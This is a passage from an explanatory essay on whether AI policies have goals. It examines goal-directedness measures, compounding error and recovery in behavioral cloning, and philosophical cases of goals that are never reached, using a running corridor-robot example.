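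They also tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to reach one corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score for the intended goal fell toward zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal region, even though the policies were optimal for the larger region. Many policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying.

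#### The measure depends on the modeled environment

MEG averages over the situations the policy meets in the modeled environment. If every run in the corridor starts in the middle lane and nobody pushes the robot, all four clones act alike, so they must receive the same score even if they would act differently elsewhere.

To see how pushes change the result in a simplified case, suppose a robot stands one step from the end of the corridor, in either the left or the middle lane, and can only keep its lane or move one lane to the right. Utility is 1 if the robot reaches the charger, which is in the middle lane, and 0 otherwise. Clones B and C always end in the middle lane, while A and D always keep their lane.

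| Share of runs that begin in the left lane | MEG of B and C | MEG of A and D |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The rows show the same clones in different environments. In the last row, A and D always miss the charger, but the unsigned measure gives them the same score as if they always reached it. Scores from undisturbed runs don't measure recovery, and if the evaluator disturbs the system, the score depends on how often.

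MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves take them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that intervening on a system and checking which goal still predicts its behavior might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this for future work.

The measure also treats A and D alike, because it calculates expected utility from the environment as modeled and doesn't represent false beliefs separately. An evaluator can allow for ignorance by specifying that the robot's decision doesn't depend on its lane. If 10% of runs begin in the left lane, staying in its lane is then the robot's best choice, and D's score rises from 0.37 to 0.69. A's score rises by the same amount. To tell them apart, the evaluator would have to include situations in which they act differently,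 such as a charger at the end of another lane.

### Goals for situations that never arise

MacDermott and colleagues evaluate a policy in an environment that the evaluator specifies. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024), the environment is instead part of what an observer attributes to the system, and need not resemble the real one. The observer attributes a teleo-environment, a single mathematical object that combines beliefs about how the world responds to the system's actions with a goal that specifies when success occurs. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy maximizes the probability of succeeding at least once in the attributed world.

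This condition excludes very little. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy in some teleo-environment. The proof constructs an environment where success occurs with probability 3/4 at each step as long as the system has done exactly what the policy prescribes. After a single departure, success becomes impossible. The policy is therefore certain to succeed eventually, and any other policy has some chance of failing.

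Clone A is a deterministic policy, so the proof applies to it. An observer can say that A wants to succeed and believes it will lose any chance of success if it ever does anything except drive forward. This attribution fits A's behavior perfectly, but the observer must already know what A does to construct it. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such explanations will rarely if ever be fruitful. They also say that their framework cannot yet rank attributions as better or worse, as Dennett's account requires. They see their theorem as a challenge to attempts to distinguish agents from non-agents by behavior alone, because being optimal for some goal doesn't set some deterministic systems apart from others.

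Another of their results concerns unfamiliar states more directly. If an attribution makes exactly one policy optimal, then while the system follows that policy, every input must have a nonzero probability at every step in the attributed world. If an input had zero probability, the system could respond to it in any way without lowering its chance of success, so more than one policy would be optimal.

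Suppose an observer attributes to a clone the goal of reaching the charger and the belief that the corridor has only one lane. Nothing the clone does in a side lane then counts against the attribution, because all four clones act optimally in a world without side lanes. The observer can therefore consistently say that A has the expert's goal, however often it fails to steer back. But the attribution no longer predicts anything about side lanes, so it can't explain why B and C return to the middle while A does not. If the observer instead attributes a belief that gives side lanes even a tiny probability, and that changing lanes there would lead to the charger, A is no longer optimal given its supposed beliefs, and the observer needs some other false belief to explain its behavior.

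An observer might also want the attributed beliefs to change sensibly as the system gets new information. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for an attributed world, it remains optimal after each step for an updated version of that world. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, but it also assumes that success has not yet occurred, because further actions matter only in that case. The theorem covers only inputs that are possible in the attributed world. If that world has no side lanes, the update is undefined when the clone enters one, and the observer needs a new attribution.

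The framework can also represent limited agents by comparing a policy only with others that share its limits. In one example, a driver wants to take the second exit from a motorway but has no memory and cannot tell the exits apart. The driver's best policy is to turn off at each exit with probability one half. This policy succeeds only a quarter of the time, but it is fully determined by the goal and the driver's limits. As with AlphaGo, we can attribute a goal to a policy that does not often achieve it.

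### Missing cheese, a stone and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with three variations on the mouse.

In the first case, the grid contains no cheese. No strategy is better than any other, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese, and Rajcic and Søgaard say the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system scores zero for a utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, which makes all behaviors equally goal-directed toward cheese. But a score of zero means only that this utility function predicts the behavior no better than guessing. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence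 does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

The example shows that the measure can miss a goal that the intentional stance would attribute. A mouse might search every corner of the empty grid because it falsely believes there is cheese somewhere. Its goal and belief together predict the search, but the measure is zero because it is calculated from the true environment, which has no cheese. An evaluator could test the same mouse in grids that contain cheese, or assign utility to visiting the places where cheese used to be.

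The second variation replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so its random behavior and its optimal behavior are the same. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the zero-influence result may already cover this case. The upper limit on the score also implies a score of zero, because with only one available action the maximum is ln 1 = 0. Dennett could treat the stone like the lectern, since physics already predicts that it will stay put.

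In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the zero-influence result settles this case, because a modeler may include an arrow from the mouse's choice to the outcome even though every choice has the same value. The definition still gives zero, because when all actions have equal utility, the model policy is uniform for every β and cannot do better than the uniform predictor. But if the modeler assigns different utilities to falling in sooner and falling in later, the mouse's direction may affect its utility, and its score can then be positive. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that measuring an agent's capabilities separately could in theory deal with such cases.

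They argue more broadly that a goal has no single correct description. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They also point out that the measure assumes there is only one agent in the environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. They conclude that a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system.

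Dennett could accept much of this. In "True Believers" he describes a realist view, on which having a belief is like being infected with a virus, and an interpretationist view, on which it is more like having style or talent. His own position draws on both. Only someone who adopts the intentional stance can see the pattern, but the observer doesn't decide whether the resulting predictions come true. Similarly, an evaluator using MEG chooses the utility function, the variables and the environment, and the policy's behavior then determines the score. In the simplified corridor, an evaluator who assumes that 10% of runs begin in the left lane gives clone A a score of 0.37, while one who assumes 50% gives it 0. They agree about everything A does but disagree about how often it will be in the wrong lane.

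## Why cloned policies fail to return: compounding error

How often a clone ends up in the wrong lane depends partly on its own mistakes. One mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states, where it can make more. Engineers call this compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to supervised learning's assumption that a policy will face situations like those in its training data. A clone violates this assumption because its own actions determine what it sees next.

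Ross and Bagnell also showed that the clone's extra loss compared with the expert can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, let the loss at each step be between 0 and 1, and let ε be the clone's average error rate in the states the expert visits. We can derive the bound by comparing a clone and an expert that start in the same state and meet the same chance events.

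1. Until its first mistake, the clone visits the same states as the expert. The chance that it makes its first mistake at a given step is therefore no higher than its error rate in the expert's states at that step.
2. Adding up these chances, the probability that the clone has made a mistake by any given step is at most Tε.
3. Before its first mistake, the clone costs the same as the expert. Afterwards, it may cost up to 1 more at every step.
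4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε at each step, and at most T²ε over the whole run.

With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 0.01 × 400 = 4. If each mistake affected only one step, the expected extra cost would be at most 0.2. The bound is larger because step 3 allows for a clone that never returns.

On some tasks, a clone can do as badly as the bound permits. The essay *Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially* gives an example with three states. From the starting state, the right action leads to a safe state where the expert stays without penalty, and a wrong action leads to a trap with a penalty of 1 per step. The expert spends only one of its 20 steps in the starting state, so a clone that errs there 20% of the time has an average error rate of 1% over the expert's steps. The clone falls into the trap in a fifth of its runs and receives a total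 penalty of about 20 each time, so its average penalty is about 4 per run.

### Slips in the corridor

The corridor's clones copy the expert perfectly, so they never leave the middle lane unless something pushes them. Suppose instead that each has a 1% chance, at every step in the middle lane, of switching to a side lane by mistake. Clone A drives straight on after a slip. The chance that it is in a side lane after t steps is 1 − 0.99^t, which rises from 1% after the first step to 18% after the twentieth. Adding up these chances over the run gives an average of about 2.0 steps in a side lane. Clone B returns at the next step, so it spends only one step in a side lane per slip, for an average of about 0.2 steps over the run.

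| Length of corridor | Steps in a side lane, never returning | Steps in a side lane, returning at once | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 40 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 16 |
| 80 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 64 |

Clones A and B have the same error rate in the expert's states, but when the corridor doubles in length, B's time off course doubles while A's rises by a factor of about 3.6. Clone C, which computes a route, does as well as B. Clone D also computes a route but misreads its lane, and it does as badly as A. The calculation depends only on whether a clone returns, not on how it chooses its actions.

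### DAgger and recoverability

Ross and colleagues finally kept their racing kart on the track with a method they called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the expert repeatedly corrects the clone in states the clone itself has reached. In the early rounds, the expert can do some of the driving, because a poor clone would otherwise waste time in states that a better one would never enter.

The analysis uses a recoverability constant, u, which is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a clone has error rate ε in the states that it reaches itself, its extra cost over a run of T steps is at most uTε. The proof compares runs in which the clone starts and then hands control to the expert. Letting the clone act for one more step before the handover changes the cost only if it picks a wrong action at that step, and then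 by at most u. It takes T such changes to go from the expert controlling the whole run to the clone controlling it.

In the corridor, an expert who steers straight back after a wrong lane change loses one step, so u = 1 and the bound is 1 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. If walls separate the lanes, the expert can't return either. A slip at the start then loses all 20 steps, so u = 20 and the bound rises to 4, the same as for ordinary cloning. DAgger would still record the expert's action in the side lane, which would be "forward", but a clone that learned this action perfectly would never reach the charger from there.

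Recoverability is therefore a property of the expert and the task, and it is the same for every clone. It depends on what the expert would do after a slip as well as on what is possible. If the lanes are open but the expert would drive straight on, u is as high as if there were walls. Ross and colleagues note that u stays small when the expert gets back within a few steps to roughly the states it would have been in without the slip.

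DAgger's guarantee also assumes a strongly convex training loss and enough rounds, roughly in proportion to uT. Even then, it only ensures that one of the clones trained along the way does about as well as the best single policy of the chosen type could have done on all the collected states. If no policy of that type can reproduce the expert's corrections, more corrections won't remove the remaining error. The method can also be hard for the expert. A human driver, for example, has to say how they would steer a car that isn't responding to them.

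### When cloning avoids the growth with length

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given, without asking how it depends on the amount of training data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead start from the number of recorded runs, n. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, a common training objective that penalizes a clone for giving the expert's action a low probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward that the clone loses relative to the expert is at most

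8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward available in a run, and N is the number of candidate policies. The bound does not include the number of steps, so with 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ = 5%, the clone loses at most about 8.5% of R whether a run lasts 20 steps or 20,000.

This result needs several assumptions. The candidates must include the expert's own policy, a condition called realizability, and the expert must always do the same thing in the same state. N must not grow quickly with the length of the task, as it would if the clone learned a separate policy for each step. R must not grow with length either. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the number of steps, and the bound grows in proportion to length. If the expert also acts partly at random, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the length.

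The proof counts the runs in which the clone and the expert disagree at least once, rather than the steps at which they disagree. The two visit the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement during a run is the same whichever of them is in control. Training limits that chance on the expert's runs, and therefore on the clone's.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound. In the three-state example, n recordings contain n examples of the right action in the starting state, so a suitable clone's chance of error there falls to about 1/n. Averaged over T steps, the error rate is about 1/(nT). The bound multiplies this rate by T², which gives T/n, so it grows only in proportion to the task's length. Foster and colleagues also trained clones on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards scaled so that R stayed fixed, and found that longer tasks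 did not make the clones worse relative to the expert.

Their theorem explains how a clone can do well without being able to recover. A clone that meets its conditions seldom leaves the expert's course, but it may be unable to return if something else displaces it. In their original form, without slips, all four corridor clones reach the charger when nobody pushes them. The theorem no longer applies if they receive a push that never occurred during recording, because that changes the task.

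Realizability is also a strong assumption. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that a self-driving car often perceives the road differently from a human driver, which can make perfect imitation impossible. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) address this case in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. If the clone reaches states that the expert never visits, it effectively cannot learn from the recordings how to recover, and growth on the order of T²ε is unavoidable in the worst case unless the clone can consult the expert again.

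The prospects are better if the expert visits all those states at least occasionally. If no state is more than C times as common in the clone's runs as in the expert's, the extra cost of ordinary cloning is at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. Spencer and colleagues show that, with a simulator, the original recordings can be enough to remove the factor C. No such C exists in the corridor, because the expert never enters a side lane.

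### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A clone that chooses between "forward" and "change lanes" can match the expert exactly, but one that outputs a steering angle can almost never do better than come very close. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that this undermines the use of discrete-action guarantees for continuous actions, because those guarantees depend on how often the clone matches the expert exactly. They prove that when actions are continuous, tiny errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that seem safe.

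"Safe" here means stable in the sense that if two copies of the system start in different positions and receive the same actions, the distance between them shrinks exponentially. If they receive different actions, the effects of those differences also fade over time. In the tasks that Simchowitz and colleagues construct, this holds both when the expert controls the system and when the system runs without the expert's feedback. The expert is deterministic, and its actions change smoothly with the state. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions, and after receiving the recordings it can't consult the expert or experiment with the system.

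Their main theorem concerns learners that produce what they call simple policies. The average action of a simple policy varies smoothly with the state, any randomness it adds is the same in every state, and it uses only the current state. An ordinary network that predicts the expert's action from the current state can meet this description. The theorem says that there is a family of tasks in which a learner can make its error on the expert's states small, on the order of some value e, but every learner restricted to simple policies has an expected extra cost in at least one task of at least

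c × min(1.05^T × e, 1/(M L²))

The constant c does not depend on T, L limits how steep the policy can be, and M limits how curved it can be. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The second term caps this growth, and the cap is lower for policies with looser limits.

The proof relies on two systems that look the same in the recordings but need opposite corrections. Each state has two coordinates, x and y, and x is the deviation to be removed. In the recordings used to compare the systems, x is always zero. Setting the free parameter in the construction to 0.4 gives the following rules for x when a clone copies the expert's response to y:

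- In system 1, x(next) = (1.4 + a) × x.
- In system 2, x(next) = (−0.9 + a) × x.

The number a is the clone's response to a deviation in x. The expert for system 1 uses a = −1.4 and the expert for system 2 uses a = 0.9, and each removes the deviation in one step. The clone cannot infer either value from the recordings, because x was always zero in them.

| Clone's response a | Change in x per step, system 1 | Change in x per step, system 2 |
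|---|---|---|
| −1.4 | × 0 | × −2.3 |
| 0.9 | × 2.3 | × 0 |
| −0.25 | × 1.15 | × −1.15 |

No value of a works in both systems. With the best compromise, −0.25, a deviation of 1 mm still grows to about 16 mm after 20 steps and more than a meter after 50. Doing nothing would be safe, because both systems settle by themselves. System 1 settles because y pulls x back. But in the recordings, the expert cancels the effect of y on x, so a clone that copies the expert also removes that pull.

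Simchowitz and colleagues trained several kinds of policy on a system of this type. With standard cloning, the policy performed worse in use as training went on, even though its error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy over long runs, because the system was stable enough to damp their effects.

A policy that is not simple can avoid exponential growth in error. In this example, it could use a = −1.4 on odd steps and a = 0.9 on even steps, which would remove the deviation within two steps in either system. A policy with memory could also infer which system it is in from how its last action changed x. But Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that, in some systems with enough dimensions that the expert stabilizes but that may be unstable without control, error can grow exponentially for every learner that receives only the expert's recordings. This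 holds even if the learner's policy has memory, acts at random or changes abruptly with the state.

### Action chunking and noise injection

Zhang and colleagues prove that two common practices in robotics prevent the error from growing exponentially, each under different conditions. One is action chunking, in which the policy observes the current state and then carries out a sequence of actions before observing again. During the sequence it can't react to its own deviation, so it can't repeatedly apply a wrong correction. If the system settles by itself, the deviation shrinks in the meantime.

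The theorem on chunking requires that the real system be stable without feedback and that no policy's actions change too sharply with the state. It also requires that the chunks come from a policy that would be stable in some simulated model of the system, even an inaccurate one. If the policy executes long enough chunks, the error along the whole path is at most a constant times the error on the expert's states, however long the task. The required chunk length depends on how quickly deviations die out. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action does not guarantee this bound.

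Executing slightly longer action chunks greatly improved success on a simulated task of hanging up a tool. But chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated running body that isn't stable without feedback. Robot arms are often more like the tool task because a low-level controller keeps the arm close to whatever position the policy commands.

Action chunking fits awkwardly with the cybernetic account, in which purposeful behavior depends on feedback from the target. A chunked policy uses feedback less often than an ordinary clone, yet it may stay closer to the expert's course. Much of the correction comes from the arm's controller or the physics of the task, so a recovery test on the whole robot would partly measure their contribution.

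Noise injection is for systems that may be unstable without control. While the expert performs the task, the experimenter adds a small random disturbance to each action before the robot carries it out. The recording stores the expert's intended action, so it shows how the expert responds to small deviations. Some runs have no added noise.

The corresponding theorem assumes that the expert keeps the system stable, that the expert, the system and the learned policy are smooth, and that the noise stays below a limit set by that smoothness. If half the runs are free of noise, the error along the path is at most proportional to the task length times the training error, divided by the square of the noise level. The experimenter collects the data only once, whereas DAgger queries the expert repeatedly.

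Training on the noisy actions instead of the intended ones severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah. Using only noisy runs can leave an error that more data won't remove, because the disturbances shift the expert's average path. Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform random noise may be unsuitable for delicate manipulation, and that some control methods don't meet the smoothness condition.

In the corridor, if noise sometimes moved the expert into a side lane, the recordings would also include the action "move to the middle", and clone A could learn clone B's rule. This correction would be enough to make the robot return, whether or not it amounts to a goal.

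### Learners that infer the goal

Perhaps cloned policies fail to return because cloning copies the expert's actions without learning their purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behavior, then looks for a policy that scores well on it. If not learning the purpose causes this failure, inverse reinforcement learning should do better with the same recordings.

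The 2025 lower bound covers some of these learners. Simchowitz and colleagues define a learning algorithm as any procedure that turns the recordings into a policy without further contact with the expert or the system. They explicitly apply their result to behavioral cloning and to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data about actions and their rewards. *Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially* adds inverse reinforcement learning. Its inclusion follows from the definition if the learner has only the recordings, doesn't know how the system responds, and returns a simple policy. If the learner returns another kind of policy, only the weaker results for broader classes of policy and the theorem about unstable systems can apply.

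Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning fall outside the definition because the learner knows how the system works or can experiment with it. Foster and colleagues cite earlier results in which longer tasks hurt such learners less than they hurt cloning. Simchowitz and colleagues explain that a learner that knew the true system could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable, although the search might take a very long time.

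In the main theorem, every task in the family has the same cost function, so a learner could know exactly what counts as success and still fail. In the two-system example, it could know that x should be zero without knowing whether to respond to a deviation with −1.4 or 0.9. To work out the right correction from the goal, it would also need to know how the system responds to its actions.

### What missing data implies about goals

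If the recordings a clone learned from contain no corrections and no information about what its actions would do off course, it will probably fail to return whether or not it has the expert's goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of clones with the goal recover under these conditions and 10% of clones without it do. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a failure should lower the probability that the clone has the goal only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or about 47%. In the earlier example of a more discriminating test, a failure lowered it to one in eight.

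One might object that missing data predicts failure only for a system that needs an example of every correction. Clone C returned from the side lane without an example of how to do so. If a clone fails because it has no example to copy, that may be what it means to lack the goal, and missing data and a missing goal would then be compatible explanations.

The objection is right that a clone may lack both the data and the goal, as A does. But besides pursuing the charger, C used the fact that changing lanes would move it sideways. That information must have come from somewhere other than the expert's recordings, such as earlier training or its designer, because the recordings contain only the action "forward". Without it, a robot could see the charger ahead and to the right and aim to reach it without being able to tell which action would help.

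The theorem shows that a correct goal doesn't determine the correct action. This counts against premise (2) of the argument from failure, that whatever has a goal steers back toward it, unless the premise also requires the system to know enough about the consequences of its actions. The theorem does not show that the failing policy itself has a goal. The learner may know the cost function, but the policy it produces is just a smooth rule from states to actions, and someone may reasonably deny that such a rule has any goal.

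A failure to return is therefore stronger evidence against a goal when ignorance can't explain it. Suppose a robot changes lanes correctly to avoid a box but drives straight on after being pushed into a side lane. It has the relevant skill, so its failure is better evidence that it isn't aiming for the charger, although it might still have misread its lane as D did. Repeating a correction while the deviation grows is also stronger evidence against a goal in a system that can remember what it just did than in one that can't. In some unstable systems, though, there is no time to learn from the first few responses, so memory wouldn't help.

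### Worst cases and actual clones

An upper bound like T²ε limits how badly a clone can do, and most clones may do better. The 2025 lower bounds show that, for any learner of the relevant kind, at least one task in a constructed family is hard. Neither type of result explains why a particular robot leaves its course.

Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning gave excellent results on the benchmarks commonly used to test imitation learning. Those tasks were simple, and the policies could represent the expert's behavior, so the benchmarks did not capture the harder forms of compounding error. The car that Kieto saw return from off the road also shows that a lack of corrections in the demonstrations doesn't guarantee failure.

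Failures with other causes can look like the result of missing corrections. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that learns to brake if it has just braked. In the recordings, the previous action predicts the next one almost perfectly, so the clone's error rate on them is low. When the clone drives, one mistaken touch of the brake leads to another, and the car stays stopped. They think the clone relies on this misleading cue because it has limited data or because its policy can't represent the expert.

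There is strong evidence that the racing kart failed because its training data lacked corrections. Adding the expert's corrections fixed the failure, while adding more laps of ordinary driving did not. When a robot has failed only once and no such comparison has been made, the theorems show only that missing data could have caused the failure.

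## Cases of a goal without recovery

A single system that has a goal but doesn't steer back toward it would refute premise (2) of the argument from failure. Clone D may be such a system, but it is disputed whether D has a goal. Animals and people make better test cases, because we usually have other evidence of what they are trying to do.

### Snakes, patients and searchers

A snake striking at a frog may have a goal but be unable to recover when the frog moves. According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, the strike is probably too fast for nerve signals to travel from the snake's eye to its brain and on to its muscles in time to correct it. If the frog jumps after the strike has begun, the snake misses because it can't perceive the change in time to use it, even though it can move well enough.

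A defender of premise (2) can reply that the test ended too soon. A snake that misses may strike again, and over several strikes it does steer back toward the frog. But if the frog escapes after the first strike, there is no second strike to observe. The defender then has to say that the snake would have struck again if the frog had stayed within reach, which is not a claim about what the snake did.

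The other example in the 1943 essay is a patient with damage to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. At rest, the patient shows no obvious problem. But when someone asks the patient to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings back and forth, and the swings grow as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. In the simple model of control by error, if each correction is 2.2 times the right size, an error of 1 cm becomes 1.2 cm on the other side, then 1.44 cm on the first side, and about 6 cm after ten corrections.

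The patient perceives the error and responds in the right direction but can't control the size of the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that "the purpose will not be fulfilled", so they assume the patient has one. In their view, a person who acts voluntarily selects a purpose, such as drinking, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. They call this a physiological fact, not an interpretation. On that account, the patient has selected the same purpose as a healthy person.

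Some people have goals that no skill would let them reach. Israel Scheffler raised the problem of someone who searches for a thing that doesn't exist. A chemist might spend years looking for an element that nature does not contain. The chemist can act and perceive but falsely believes that the element exists. If a fire destroys the laboratory, the chemist may rebuild it and continue the search. But this isn't recovery, because recovery means returning to a course that reaches the target, and no course leads to an element that doesn't exist.

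The cybernetic account requires signals from the goal at some time, so this case is awkward for it, because a nonexistent element sends none. Tugby mentions one possible answer, which is that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, and this representation determines what the goal is even if the system never reaches it. He objects that it is hard to see how simple systems could literally have representations. That objection is weaker for a large network than for a thermostat, but someone would still have to find the representation in the network.

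In an example from Douglas Ehring, a man called Smith wants to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light, which is impossible. He presumably has a false belief about physics, but correcting it would not help him reach his target and might make him give up. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe a less extreme case, in which a migrating bird keeps heading for a breeding ground after climate change has made it unusable.

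Anyone who rejects these examples because they simply assume the goals in question has to say that the patient isn't trying to drink, even though the patient agreed to the request, picked up the glass and would presumably drink if somebody held it steady. It is more plausible that premise (2) is false as stated.

### The cat at the mousehole

Braithwaite's account has trouble with systems that never reach their goals, which Tugby calls the problem of failure. The usual repair is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances. Tugby tests this repair on Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole when no mouse comes out.

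> The cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to appear, the cat would catch it, adapting its behavior as needed.

This definition gives the right answer for a cat that waits in vain. Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream, which raises the separate problem of which goal the crouching serves. But according to Tugby, the definition fails in the same ways as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility or solubility, by what objects would do.

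In 1994, C. B. Martin gave a well-known counterexample to those attempts. He imagined a machine that cuts the power to a live wire the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live beforehand, yet it is false that current would flow if a conductor touched it. Martin called such a machine a fink. In Tugby's version for goals, the cat's owner would offer it some salmon as soon as the mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse, so it is false that the cat would catch it, even though the cat was waiting for a mouse until that moment.

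Lowell Nissen had described similar cases in 1981. In one, somebody wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. In another, somebody wants to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle almost at once. Tugby treats both as finks, but only the person at the door loses the goal. The injured person may still want to lift the weight but can no longer do it.

David Lewis tried to protect definitions of dispositions from finks by holding fixed the internal property that produces the response. Tugby adapts this to the cat by saying that if a mouse appeared, and the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties for long enough, it would catch the mouse. A cat that turns to the salmon hasn't kept those properties, so the salmon is no longer a counterexample. Tugby leaves open which properties they are. If one of them is the desire for a mouse, the definition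 relies on the idea it was meant to explain.

An experimenter can freeze a clone's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but that isn't enough to satisfy Lewis's clause. A push changes what the clone observes, and the same weights may produce a different kind of behavior in response, just as the salmon changes the cat's behavior without any retraining. A clone that was heading for the charger may therefore no longer be trying to reach it once it is in the side lane, even though its weights are the same.

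### Interference that leaves the goal in place

Lewis's clause also does not cover outside interference. Alexander Bird's example is a pile of uranium above its critical mass, which is disposed to undergo a chain reaction. Boron rods in the pile absorb the radiation and prevent the reaction, apparently without changing the uranium's intrinsic properties. Philosophers call such an influence an antidote or a mask.

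Ehring described a bird of prey that intends to kill its prey but regularly only wounds it. Tugby suggests that the prey might cast unusual shadows that disorient the bird. The bird would then still have its goal, but the shadows would prevent it from succeeding. This case is less clear than the uranium example because disorientation is a change inside the bird. A pane of glass between the bird and its prey would be a clearer example.

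Some philosophers think a mask can also be internal, so that one part of a system prevents another from having its usual effect. Clone D fits this description because its route-finding works, but the faulty lane reading keeps it from getting the robot to the charger.

In 1976, Andrew Woodfield considered how a defender of the cybernetic account, which he did not accept himself, could exclude all such interference. The defender could add the proviso that the system's behavior would have led to the outcome if there had been no obstacles, counting the absence of something essential as an obstacle. Tugby replies that the defender has to explain what an obstacle is. A complete list would be endless. If an obstacle is instead anything that prevents the outcome, the proviso means only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it.

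Under that second definition, a push into the left lane is an obstacle for clone A because it stops A from reaching the charger. A reaches the charger when there are no obstacles, so A has the goal. But a brick would also have the goal, since the lack of anyone to carry it there counts as an obstacle too. The proviso about obstacles makes the definition cover the bird of prey and the patient, but also almost everything else.

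### Success in a suitable proportion of cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to respond in some way to a condition if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases where the condition holds. Their account avoids listing obstacles. Tugby calls it one of the more promising recent proposals about dispositions, but notes that critics have found problems with it, including a new worry about triviality.

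We can extend the idea to goals by saying that a system has a goal if it would reach the target from a suitable proportion of the situations it might be in. Salmon and shadows then don't count against a system having a goal, as long as they are rare. In the corridor, we can count the cells from which each clone would reach the charger, assuming C changes lanes at the first opportunity. No clone can reach it from the last cell of a side lane, so the maximum is 58 of 60.

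| Clone | Cells from which it reaches the charger | The same, with a correct lane reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 58 | 58 |
| C | 58 | 58 |
| D | 20 | 58 |

If the cases are the 60 cells as they stand, A and D each succeed in a third of them, so no threshold can separate them. If half the cases involve a correct lane reading, D's average rises to 39 cells, or 65%, while A's stays at 33%. But an observer who includes cases with a correct reading has in effect already decided that D's misreading is an interference rather than part of D.

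The proportion also depends on the surroundings. A bird that always hunts among disorienting shadows would fail in nearly every case unless the observer included places where it never hunts. Smith would fail in every physically possible case, so he would not count as having his goal under any threshold above zero.

### Goal-directedness as a power

Tugby thinks the difficulties justify trying another approach, though he doesn't claim to have proved that no definition of this kind can work. He treats goal-directedness as a real property that explains what a system would do, and suggests that it may be a power, like solubility. A system can be directed toward a goal it never reaches, just as salt that never gets wet is still soluble.

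A goal-directed power would still be plastic and persistent, since whatever has it could find ways around some obstacles. Tugby's view therefore keeps a connection between goals and recovery, with recovery as a symptom of the goal, but circumstances can hide that connection indefinitely.

Tugby doesn't say how plastic and persistent a power must be to count as goal-directed, and he accepts that most or even all powers might qualify if the threshold is low. He also finds it unclear whether the view can cover impossible goals, since it is odd to say Smith has a power to do something physically impossible.

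The view also does not settle whether D has the goal. One believer in powers could say that D already has the power to reach the charger from a side lane and that the misreading masks it. Another could say that D would acquire the power only when somebody corrected the reading, just as a person who could learn Finnish cannot yet speak it. If being able to acquire the power were enough for having the goal, A would have the goal too, because retraining on the expert's corrections could give it the power. The first believer can distinguish D from A by pointing out that D needs no new training.

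### Giving up as evidence of a goal

Barandiaran and Rama ask what a system does over the whole course of an action, including after it fails. They set three requirements for goal-directed behavior.

1. The goal must shape the behavior from the start. Somebody who happens upon a 50-euro note was not walking in order to find it, but then bends down in order to pick it up.
2. While acting, the system must be able to compensate for disturbances or to switch to another strategy if something blocks the way.
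3. The result must affect what the system does next. After success, it moves on to something else. After failure, it tries again in a way that is sensitive to the goal, tries another method, or abandons the goal for a different one.

The second requirement concerns what the system could do, so an action that meets no disturbance can still satisfy it. Barandiaran and Rama also observe that adjusting after a failed attempt is compensation when viewed over a longer period. This supports the defender's reply about the snake, because a series of strikes can include corrections even though a single strike does not.

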